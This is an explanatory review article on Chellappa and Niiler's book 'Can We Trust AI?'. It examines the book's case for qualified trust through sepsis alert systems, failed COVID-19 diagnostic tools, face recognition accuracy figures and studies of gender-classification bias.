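# "Can We Trust AI?" by Rama Chellappa and Eric Niiler: its argument, its cases and its reception

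## The book, its answer and its reviewers

*Can We Trust AI?* is an introduction to artificial intelligence for general readers by Rama Chellappa, a computer-vision researcher at Johns Hopkins University, with the science writer Eric Niiler. Johns Hopkins University Press published it on 15 November 2022 in the Johns Hopkins Wavelengths series, in which the university's Bloomberg Distinguished Professors present their research to the public. Chellappa answers the title's question with a "qualified yes". The book appeared about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into everyday conversation, so it describes the field just before that change.

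Chellappa and Niiler's *Can We Trust AI?* has five chapters and roughly 200 small pages. The first chapter covers the history of AI, the next three cover medicine, face recognition and self-driving cars, and the last looks at the future. The publisher's description also mentions interviews with leading researchers. The physician Mark K. Huntington (2025), in a review also titled *Can We Trust AI?*, adds that the opening chapter compares how North America, Europe and China have adopted and regulated AI, and touches on predictive policing and social credit scores. The chapter introduces AI ethics through Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two rules.

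Chellappa grew up in Chennai, India. In a 2023 podcast interview, AI Decodes the System's *Decoding the Book "Can We Trust AI?"*, he recalls following the 1969 Moon landing on the radio and then watching a film about it at the American consular office, which drew him to engineering. In another podcast interview, given within days of the book's publication, he told Singularity Radio's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* that he took his first AI course in the spring of 1978, as a graduate student at Purdue University in Indiana. He has spent the four decades since then mostly on computer vision, the part of AI that extracts information from images. He said in the same interview that the book combines his own work in three areas with wider questions about the technology. Because he builds the kind of systems he is judging, he knows their faults at first hand but also has a stake in their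 reputation.

Niiler has written for WIRED and The Wall Street Journal and teaches science writing at Johns Hopkins. Chellappa is credited as the author and Niiler as a collaborator ("By Rama Chellappa, With Eric Niiler"), and Chellappa says Niiler helped find the ideas and structure the arguments.

### From written rules to examples

When Chellappa took that first course, AI was in a slump. The field dates from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and its early researchers wrote programs that proved theorems or played checkers and chess. By 1978, he told Singularity Radio, the first round of rule-based systems had failed to deliver what people expected. Programmers had built those systems by writing experts' knowledge of a field, called domain knowledge, into them as rules. He gave AI Decodes the System the example of chess, in which programmers supplied the rules and the machine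 searched some thirty moves ahead and beat grandmasters.

This approach suits chess because a few rules define the game completely. It is harder to apply to photographs because nobody can write down everything that makes a patch of pixels a car, from any side, in any light, or half hidden behind a bus.

Machine learning avoids this difficulty by fitting a program to examples, so that people don't have to write its rules by hand. For example, an engineer who wants a program that detects vehicles collects many thousands of photographs, and people label each one "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The program starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, or weights, which she sets at random. For each photograph, the formula uses the brightness of the pixels to calculate a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the picture contains a vehicle. A second formula, the loss, measures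 how far that number is from the correct label. The computer uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. After many passes through the photographs, errors become rare. Finally, the engineer tests the detector on photographs she did not use for fitting, because a formula with enough weights can reproduce the labels of its own examples and still be useless on new ones.

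Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where b is another adjustable number, and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. Chellappa mentions the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The nonlinear step lets later layers respond to combinations of the features that earlier layers have picked out. The network can then detect edges at first, then perhaps wheels and windows, and eventually a whole vehicle. Without that step, any number of layers would amount to one big weighted sum. Chellappa loosely compares this arrangement to the hierarchy of visual processing in the brain.

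He dates the popularity of data-driven methods from 2012 and attributes it to powerful computers and plentiful data. A network with very many weights needs very many examples, or it will memorise the few it has. It also needs a powerful computer, because a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units takes a million multiplications per example, and fitting the network means going through all the examples many times. A central processing unit, the main chip of an ordinary computer, has a few powerful cores that work through a program largely in sequence. A graphics processing unit has thousands of simpler cores, because its designers meant it to compute the colours of many pixels at once. A network's multiplications can run in parallel, so the graphics chip finishes them far sooner. Huntington singles out the book's account of the switch from central to graphics processors as one that a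 lay reader can follow.

The change meant that systems took on the defects of the data they depend on. Chellappa points to a standard result in statistics that noise in measurements can make estimates systematically wrong as well as less precise.

### Four concerns

Huntington reports that Chellappa identifies four areas of concern:

- Bias: a system makes more errors for some groups of people than for others.
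- Domain shift: accuracy can fall when the data in use differ from the data in training.
- Privacy: AI needs data about people, who may not know what they have given away.
- Cyberattack: outsiders may break into a system or feed it inputs that make it go wrong.

This list of four is the reviewer's one-sentence summary, and Chellappa's interviews largely support it. "There are four things we talk about," he told Singularity Radio when the conversation turned to trust, but he then told a story about cricket without naming them. Over the two interviews, he does raise all of Huntington's four separately.

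Most of these problems come from the move from rules to examples. A chess program applies the same rules to every player in every country, but a vehicle detector depends on the photographs used to train it. If they all show sunny streets, its training has not prepared it for snow. A face recognition system trained on few faces from one group will probably do worse on that group. Collecting the pictures also raises privacy concerns. Cyberattacks are an older problem that affects all software, but learning from examples has added a new form, the adversarial attack, in which a deliberate and often slight change to an input produces a wrong output.

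### Explanations, accountability and the umpire

On Singularity Radio, Chellappa called interpretability, which is not among Huntington's four, "extremely important". Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why a system gave the output it did. He said that most people watch television without knowing how the set works, but a television does not decide what they should eat. Older machine-learning methods were easier to follow. A decision tree is a series of simple questions that a person can read from top to bottom. The nearest-neighbour method classifies a new case by finding the most similar known cases, which anyone can look up. A hierarchical Bayesian model sets out which factors influence which others and attaches probabilities to the links. A deep network is harder to follow because it has only its weights, often millions of them, which mean nothing individually.

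Chellappa replies that engineers have some ways of tracing which layer of a network contributes to a decision. More important to him, they can probe the network with chosen inputs, find where it fails, and repair it. Probing is useful for learning when a system goes wrong, but someone whose loan application a system has rejected wants to know why, and probing doesn't explain that. Chellappa shifts from explaining individual decisions to identifying failures when he says that transparency "means we should be able to say when it has issues".

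He also thinks that an algorithm is easier to examine than a person. An algorithm returns the same output for the same input, he argues, whereas a person may decide differently after a bad day. This is true of fixed classifiers like those he has built, but less true of chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random. Chellappa himself explains, in an interview that AI Decodes the System released on 9 January 2023, that a child who talks to ChatGPT will have a different conversation every time, unlike one who plays a CD. Engineers can still test a chatbot, but they have to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answer is wrong.

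Chellappa considers disclosure a large part of accountability. Drug makers cannot test a medicine on eight billion people, so they test what they can and print the known side effects. He would treat his own vehicle detector the same way. If it fails in the rain, he should warn people in advance not to use it then. He admits that developers cannot foresee every problem, and he wants someone ready to withdraw a failing product, fix it and release it again.

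Steven Parton, who hosted the Singularity Radio interview, pressed Chellappa with a case Parton had learned about in a computer science course. A form for entering cancer patients' radiation doses had a bug. If a user highlighted the old figure and deleted it, the form kept the old digits alongside the new ones, so a patient who should have received 30 units would receive 3,030. Parton asked who is accountable when a bridge builder has to satisfy so many requirements and a programmer needs no licence. Chellappa answered with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which regulators grounded after a sensor problem that pilots did not know how to handle. He said Boeing was accountable and suffered heavily. He wants medical AI to be evaluated as rigorously as the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates medicines, and he wants buyers such as the Navy and the Air Force to employ people who can check what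 they are buying. He does not believe in one set of rules for all AI, because a demand such as "it should work everywhere" is too general to define.

The Boeing example is more of a problem for Chellappa than he acknowledges. As he recalls it, the Federal Aviation Administration had let the company come up with its own certifications, so the aircraft was regulated and certified but still had the fault. Likewise, a rule requiring AI to be evaluated does little unless the evaluator is independent of the maker and competent to find faults, and Chellappa himself says that people with the right knowledge are hard to find. His answer also does not settle Parton's point about licences for programmers, because it places responsibility on the company, mostly after the harm has occurred.

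The cricket story is about who should make the final decision. Chellappa said players once could not question an umpire's decision. The sport then introduced the Decision Review System, which includes a ball tracker and a microphone near the batter. When the fielding side claims a catch, the batter is out only if the ball touched the bat. Crowd noise can drown out the faint sound of contact, so officials check the recording. The umpire still makes the first decision, but players can appeal, and officials sometimes overturn it based on the evidence.

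Chellappa likes the idea of technology that helps an expert examine the data, but he would not let AI overrule the expert, as technology can overrule the umpire in cricket. Humans "have to be the final arbiter", he said, because experience and domain knowledge count. A moment later he described human and machine as making the decision "jointly", which is a weaker condition, and he did not explain what would happen if they disagreed.

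Cricket is also an unusually easy case. A human arbiter is a safeguard only with enough time and information to disagree with the machine, and cricket officials have both. The ball either touched the bat or it did not, everyone can hear the recording, and play stops while the officials check. But nobody can verify a forecast about a patient on the day a system makes it, and a self-driving car in traffic cannot stop while someone reviews its decision.

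### The qualified yes

At the end of her interview with Chellappa, Amber Ivey, the host of AI Decodes the System, asked him the question on the book's cover, and he answered "qualified yes". He did not list the qualifications at that point, but across both interviews they are roughly that engineers should measure a system's known faults, tell users about them and reduce them, and that a person who knows what faults remain should make the final decision. He says bias can be reduced, but perhaps not to zero, and that reducing it involves a trade-off with the system's accuracy.

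Put this way, the answer is conditional. It gives readers reason to trust a system that meets the conditions, but leaves open how many systems in use meet them.

Chellappa sounds more optimistic about AI than his conditions for trusting it would suggest. He told Singularity Radio that he hoped the book would offer "comforting arguments" to people who fear new technology, and said of AI, "I do think it will make things better." He agreed when Ivey summed up his position as AI with humans, as opposed to AI versus humans. His optimism rests partly on the general tendency of technologies to improve, as cars did from the Model T to the Tesla. That tendency is real and is a reason to expect better systems later, but it doesn't resolve the title's question for a patient or driver who has to decide whether to rely on the present one.

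His other main argument is that AI should be compared with people, who also make mistakes. Parton took him to be suggesting that we hold AI to a higher standard than we apply to each other. The comparison is fair, and there is a good case for using a system that makes fewer errors than the people it assists. But the comparison requires error rates for both on the same task, and a general reminder that humans are fallible doesn't provide them. There is also some justification for the higher standard, because a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that has installed it, while a tired doctor's mistakes affect only one clinic.

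### Reviews

The book has received few independent responses. The publisher quotes two publications in its publicity, but the first quotation is probably not from a review. It comes from Inside Higher Ed, an American news site about universities, which credits the book with interviews with researchers "pushing the boundaries of AI for the world's benefit". The publisher's own description has the same phrase, and the two texts share nineteen consecutive words. The main addition in the Inside Higher Ed sentence is that the book "responds with a qualified affirmative".

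The sentence most likely comes from "Our Own Devices", a survey of new university press titles on information technology that the columnist Scott McLemee wrote for Inside Higher Ed, apparently in October 2022, before the book came out. McLemee's previews draw openly on publishers' copy. In *Roundup of fall 2022 books on the Cold War and COVID* (2022), he notes that the quoted text comes from university press materials, and an earlier Inside Higher Ed preview has a similar notice about catalogue descriptions. If the sentence does come from that survey, the press is quoting its own words under a news site's name, and the quotation should count as an announcement, not as evidence that anyone at Inside Higher Ed had judged the book.

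The second quotation, from the journal *Technical Communication*, does contain a judgement. The reviewer found the historical account "thorough, and thoroughly fascinating" and thought it refreshing that Chellappa dispels the hype about AI taking over the world. However, the publisher has cut the passage in two places, and publishers choose extracts for their praise. Tom Burns, a former office director at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, also recommends the book as accessible to readers of all backgrounds. The publisher prints his endorsement with the book, so it carries less weight than a review. A search for ratings on the site Goodreads turns up none, so there is no basis for saying how the public received the book.

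That makes Huntington's review the most useful assessment. He practises and teaches in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and his review appeared in the January 2025 issue of *Family Medicine*. He must have written it much earlier, because he dates the rise of ChatGPT to "just over a year ago". He calls the book "eminently readable" and recommends it as a first introduction for lay people, among whom he includes physicians. He also finds it "a bit dated", which he considers inevitable for a printed book on such a fast-moving subject. He warns that readers with even a little knowledge of AI may find it too basic, and says that anyone who wants to learn about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, should look to regularly updated sources.

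The book's survey of what AI can do has dated the most. Its explanation of how a network learns from examples still holds, and so do its four concerns, since chatbots also learn from data. Huntington calls the four concerns a good place to start, but his other reservation is that there are other significant ones. He does not name any, but Chellappa's interviews suggest two, explainability and accountability. A system can be accurate for every group, robust, private and secure, yet give a patient no explanation of its advice and leave nobody responsible if wrong advice causes harm.

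## Medicine: sepsis alerts and the COVID-19 failures

The book's medical chapter includes a success and a failure. The success is a system that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Chellappa told Singularity Radio that chapter 2 has "a great example" of how a colleague is helping with sepsis cases. He didn't name her, but she is almost certainly Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins. Researchers there developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, or TREWS, and Saria founded Bayesian Health, the company that now sells it.

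Doctors have good reason to want such a system. At least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 die, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8%, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are also common in other illnesses.

### How TREWS works and what its study found

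Before one hospital adopted TREWS, it used an alert with written rules. The interview study *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that a warning popped up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction. TREWS uses machine learning instead. The commercial version reads 115 items from the electronic health record, according to documents that the FDA (2026) published when it cleared the product. The items include medical history, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and requests for specialist consultations. The software recalculates a patient's risk within an hour of new data arriving. If the risk passes a threshold, the record shows the flag "Sepsis Risk High" and a summary of the factors that may have triggered it.

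The main evidence for TREWS comes from a 2022 study at five hospitals. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes how the system monitored 590,736 patients and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert no clinician confirmed in that time. CIDRAP reports that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alert. This reduction is relative, so if 20 of every 100 such patients would otherwise die, it would save between three and four of them.

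Every patient in this comparison had received an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slow or missing ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Nobody assigned the prompt responses at random. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is quiet, and patients on a quiet ward probably get better care in other ways too. The comparison could instead understate the benefit of prompt responses if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Scientific American nevertheless credited the algorithm with "cutting the condition's hospital mortality rate by 18 percent", although the study showed only an association between prompt responses and lower mortality.

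Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts give firmer but more modest results. In one trial of 598 emergency patients, described in the same review, a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The review found effects on mortality only in its two non-randomised sepsis studies, one of which was the TREWS study. Another review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), covered 11 studies of alerts in emergency care, only three of which measured what happened to patients.

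### A rival that learned from doctors' suspicions

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which sells a competing sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how Karandeep Singh and his colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Singh's team found an AUC of 63%, compared with the 76–83% that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight people to find one case.

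Singh traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model fitted to such data learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but its users need warning of the cases doctors are about to miss. Much of the model's apparent skill disappeared when Singh's team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) similarly reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors request when they suspect a serious infection.

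Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with an AUC of 82–92%, and this time the outside result agreed with Epic's own. This gives some support to Chellappa's belief that technology improves once people find its faults, though it took researchers outside the company to measure this fault.

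### The pandemic test

The chapter's example of failure is COVID-19. Huntington quotes the line "This pandemic was a big test for AI and medicine" from page 56, followed by "I don't think we passed the test." He doesn't identify the speaker, who may be one of the researchers interviewed for the book rather than Chellappa.

The evidence supports this claim, regardless of who made it. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) explains that expectations were high because European doctors did not know how to manage the new disease, while China had four months of data that a program might learn from. Research teams built hundreds of tools. According to an article reposted by Low (2022), a systematic review in *The BMJ* found that those for diagnosis and prognosis predicted poorly in real clinical settings. University of Cambridge researchers examined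 more than 400 deep-learning tools for reading chest X-rays and CT scans and judged none of them usable. MIT Technology Review reported that workshops at the Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, reached a similar conclusion, and that some of the tools were potentially harmful.

Huntington attributes the failures to mislabelled data, unverified data and too few examples. *The COVID testbed and AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, picks out two cases from the magazine's article. Many teams unknowingly used a set of chest scans in which the patients without COVID-19 were children. Their programs learned to tell children from adults, which was enough to sort those scans correctly. Other programs learned to use a patient's position, because people scanned lying down were more likely to be seriously ill. Epic's first model similarly relied on something that accompanied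 the disease in its training data rather than on the disease itself.

### When the laboratory changes

Such a program can pass its developers' tests, because the scans they hold back for testing usually come from the same collection as the training scans. It fails on patients for whom the coincidence no longer holds, which is one form of domain shift.

Domain shift can also make a program fail when it has learned the right thing. Chellappa's example is pathology, in which specialists examine tissue samples under a microscope. He told Singularity Radio that samples from different laboratories look different because procedures vary slightly and microscopes differ. Suppose laboratory A stains its slides lightly and laboratory B stains them heavily. A network trained on A's slides may learn, correctly, that dark cell nuclei are a sign of cancer. On B's slides, healthy nuclei are dark too. Pixel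 brightness enters the network's weighted sums, so the darker stain alone can push a healthy sample over the threshold. A pathologist who notices the stain can allow for it, but the network hasn't learned to because it was trained only on A's slides.

Chellappa presented this as a problem researchers are still working on. He also expects medicine to need a thousand or so separate AI systems instead of one, because each disease has its own data and domain knowledge. Even a system that reads only one kind of cancer would have to work on slides from different laboratories.

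### Why most alerts are wrong

The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common the disease is. As an illustration, take a tool with 80% sensitivity, which means that it flags 80% of patients who have sepsis, and 90% specificity, which means that it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. In a unit where 5% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 40 of the 50 who have it and, wrongly, 95 of the 950 who don't. About 30% of its alerts are right. On wards where only 1% have sepsis, it flags 8 of 10 patients with the disease and 99 of the 990 without, so only about 7% are right. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of patients who have the disease, the share of correct alerts is

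sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

The tool is equally good in both places, but a nurse on the second set of wards will see about twelve false alarms for every real case.

The figures for TREWS are close to this illustration. In the study behind its clearance, which covered 7,732 visits to four hospitals, about 3% of patients had sepsis. The software flagged 79.4% of the visits with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. At those rates, the formula gives about 20% correct alerts. By the FDA's published counts, 185 of the 969 flagged visits, or 19%, involved sepsis. The share of individual flags that were correct was lower, at 11.7%, because the software can flag the same patient repeatedly.

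Wong and colleagues found both problems, domain shift and low base rates, in Epic's second version. To compare the four health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score (0–100) | Patients without sepsis flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
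| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites, even though each site had adjusted the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alarms. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, but a higher share of its alerts were correct than in Michigan because the model wrongly flagged a much smaller share of its patients without the disease. Wong's team suspects that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when patients with complex conditions develop it during a long stay. They advise every hospital to test the model locally.

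### Approval on the model of drugs

Chellappa proposes evaluating medical AI as rigorously as medicines and disclosing its known limits. He told AI Decodes the System that the FDA had apparently approved "at least 120 or so" medical procedures based on AI. That number doesn't show how demanding the approvals were, and TREWS, his own example of success, is a useful case for examining this.

The FDA received Bayesian Health's application for its sepsis software in March 2025 and cleared the product on 30 April 2026. By September 2025, Cleveland Clinic already had the software in thirteen hospitals and was planning to add more (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). A new drug would normally need approval before hospitals could prescribe it routinely.

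The standard also differed from the one for a new drug, whose maker has to show that it works in patients. TREWS went through a process called 510(k), in which the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, is for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, whereas TREWS monitors every adult in the hospital. The company's study checked the flags against physicians' later reading of the records and did not measure whether patients did better. It counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some of the correct flags may have come too late to serve as warnings.

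The study also missed one of its own targets. Bayesian Health had planned to show with 95% confidence that the software flags more than 80% of sepsis cases, but the result was 79.4%, with a margin of about five points either way. The FDA still cleared the product based on the "totality" of its performance. That may have been reasonable, since the shortfall was small and the alternative for many hospitals is a weaker tool, but it suggests that meeting the preset target was not a strict condition for clearance.

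The clearance comes much closer to what Chellappa asks for on disclosure. The public summary reports the missed target and the 11.7%. It warns that nobody has validated the software for children, maternity patients, people who have had surgery in the past 90 minutes or unstabilised trauma patients, and that staff should not base a diagnosis on a flag alone. These warnings are similar to Chellappa's example of telling users not to use a vehicle detector in the rain.

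Medical AI needs more checking after approval than a pill does, because a pill's ingredients stay the same while a hospital's patients, equipment and practices change around the software. Bayesian Health plans to monitor its product's accuracy, investigate any decline and tell users how the product is performing. This will be hard to do well because, as Wong and colleagues point out, an alert can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers often use those orders to identify sepsis in the records. A false alarm may then be counted as correct, and there is no standard solution to this problem.

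Chellappa also wants someone to be ready to withdraw a failing product and fix it. Epic did fix its model, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan result.

### Doctor, patient and AI

The last part of the remedy is the doctor. Chellappa expects medicine to involve a "triplet" of patient, doctor and AI, in which the doctor gives an opinion and adds that the AI agrees. He compares the software to a physician's assistant with a long memory, which might notice that a patient's last tetanus booster was ten years ago. The software has no medical school or residency training, he says, so the doctor has to decide how much to trust its advice.

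A sepsis flag is harder to judge than a booster reminder, which a doctor can easily check against the patient's file, and a doctor who sees mostly false alarms has reason to stop looking. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and it cites workload among the reasons, as well as the model's faults. The commentary suggests that TREWS has done better partly because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it around their work. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in their data and in the support hospitals gave them.

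An AI's second opinion is reassuring only if it is independent of the doctor's judgment. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so an alert that came just after a doctor prescribed antibiotics partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. TREWS also uses medications and consultation requests, and the published accuracy figures don't separate alerts that came before the doctor suspected sepsis from those that came after.

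Chellappa imagines a patient who trusts the doctor but asks about the "little box" offering its own advice. If the box has flagged sepsis, a good answer would include how often such flags have been right on that ward, which the doctor can know only if the hospital has measured it.

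## Face recognition and deepfakes

Face recognition is the case in the book closest to Chellappa's own work, because he has spent years building such systems. Huntington gives it three sentences and reports in one of them that AI's accuracy "has varied between 68% and 96%, depending on the study". He doesn't name a study, and nobody can judge the figures without knowing what the systems had to do.

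### How a face becomes a match

A deep network converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, or feature vector. During training, engineers adjust the network's weights until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The system then calculates a similarity score for any two lists, a and b. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them,

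a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the score passes a threshold, the system reports a match.

A false match happens when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match happens when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so whoever sets it has to decide which error matters more. A phone owner whose face doesn't match can type a passcode, but a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

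Larger searches also produce more false matches. A phone compares a new face with its owner's, while police may compare one picture with everybody in a database. If the system wrongly matches different people once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million faces will return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database.

### Where the 68% and the 96% come from

Huntington's range probably comes from a single study, which Chellappa co-wrote. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested an algorithm from 2015, one from 2016 and two from 2017. The algorithms scored 68%, 76%, 85% and 96%. If this is the source, the range reflects two years of progress rather than disagreement between studies. Chellappa helped develop the three newer algorithms.

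The figures are AUCs, the measure researchers also used for the sepsis models. Here the AUC is the probability that an algorithm gives a higher score to a random pair of photographs of the same person than to a random pair of photographs of different people. The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, which makes 96 possible comparisons. The best algorithm therefore got about 92 right and the oldest about 65. With so few pairs, each additional wrong comparison lowers the AUC by about one percentage point.

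The researchers also chose pairs that students and older algorithms had gotten wrong, so the systems would probably do better on ordinary portraits. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a police force can't use it to estimate how many false matches to expect.

The study is more useful for comparing machines with people. Chellappa and his colleagues gave the same 20 pairs to 184 people, most of whom had three months to study them. Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for legal cases, had a median score of 93%, and students had 68%. The best algorithm beat the typical examiner, though 35% of examiners beat the algorithm. Chellappa often asks what critics are comparing AI with, and this study measured human performance on one task.

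They also found good evidence for combining examiners with algorithms. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score gave a median result of 100%, better than averaging two examiners' ratings. Adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner brought no improvement, so the benefit depends on having a good algorithm.

The study's arrangement differs from the one Chellappa recommends, in which a human makes the final decision. The examiners in the study judged the photographs without seeing the algorithm's score, and neither side could overrule the other. In police work, the software usually searches the database first and an examiner reviews the faces it returns. The examiner then sees only people whom the algorithm has already rated as similar to the suspect, so the two judgments are less independent.

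### Gender Shades

Phillips and colleagues did not report error rates by race or sex, and recommended that later studies test more diverse faces. The best-known evidence on such differences comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. They noticed that 80% of the faces in one existing test collection and 86% in another were lighter-skinned, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get a high overall score.

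They assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the rest "darker". In April and May 2017 they gave the portraits to three commercial programs that label a face male or female. These were the error rates:

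| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was right on 93.7% of the faces overall but wrong on one in five darker-skinned women. Chellappa told Singularity Radio that the programs did poorly on dark-skinned men and women. All of them did poorly on darker-skinned women, but Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

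The African portraits tended to be lower in quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament has members of many skin types and publishes consistent, sharp portraits. They found the same pattern there, and all of the errors by Microsoft's system were on darker-skinned women.

*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, which assigns one of two labels to a single picture, while a recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person. Errors in one task don't directly predict errors in the other. According to *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), earlier researchers found that a picture with the wrong gender label is more likely to be part of a false non-match but less likely to be part of a false match. The results of *Gender Shades* therefore can't show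 how often police software identifies the wrong person.

### Skin or hair?

Chellappa raised a different objection, telling AI Decodes the System that the politicians in the study had similar, short hair, so the programs may have mistaken women for men. (He remembers the European politicians as Dutch.) He relies on work by Pietro Perona, whom he calls "one of my friends at Caltech".

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), by Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues including Perona, reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The team used an image generator to produce artificial faces in sets of eight. The faces in each set differed in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender, and the researchers tried to keep everything else the same. Because the generator did not always produce what the team wanted, paid participants then described each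 face.

The team trained its own two gender classifiers. When tested on the faces of real parliamentarians, both did worst with dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the artificial faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, age, facial hair, makeup and hair length mattered. Women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with long hair, whatever their skin tone.

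This is good evidence that a classifier can appear to react to skin colour when it is reacting to something else. It doesn't show that this happened in the three commercial programs, which the team did not test. The generator also made unwanted changes. It tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and a classifier might use the earrings to classify her as a woman, which could hide a real weakness on such faces. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, which had a commercial interest in the subject, although they describe these limits openly.

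*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018), a study from IBM Research, gives more direct evidence about the commercial programs. It tested IBM's own classifier on a close copy of the parliamentary dataset. Digitally lightening or darkening people's skin rarely changed the gender labels, which agrees with the Caltech result. Hair also mattered: 29 of the 33 dark-skinned women whom the program misclassified had short hair.

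But the program was still less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned women with similar hair. Among short-haired women, it correctly classified 75% of those with dark skin and 90% of those with light skin. Among long-haired women, the figures were 92% and 99.5%. About 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. Based on these figures, giving both groups the same mix of hairstyles would only reduce the overall gap from about 15 percentage points to 11. The gap also persisted when the researchers cropped out the hair and used other classifiers. They suspect that differences in facial structure and makeup contribute to it.

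Chellappa is right that skin tone may not be the direct cause, but hair length is at most part of the explanation. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves warned that people with darker skin might also have facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

The cause matters to an engineer choosing new training pictures. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, while the original result might suggest just adding dark-skinned women. The cause matters much less to the woman who gets the wrong label. If bias means more errors for some groups than for others, the programs were biased under either explanation.

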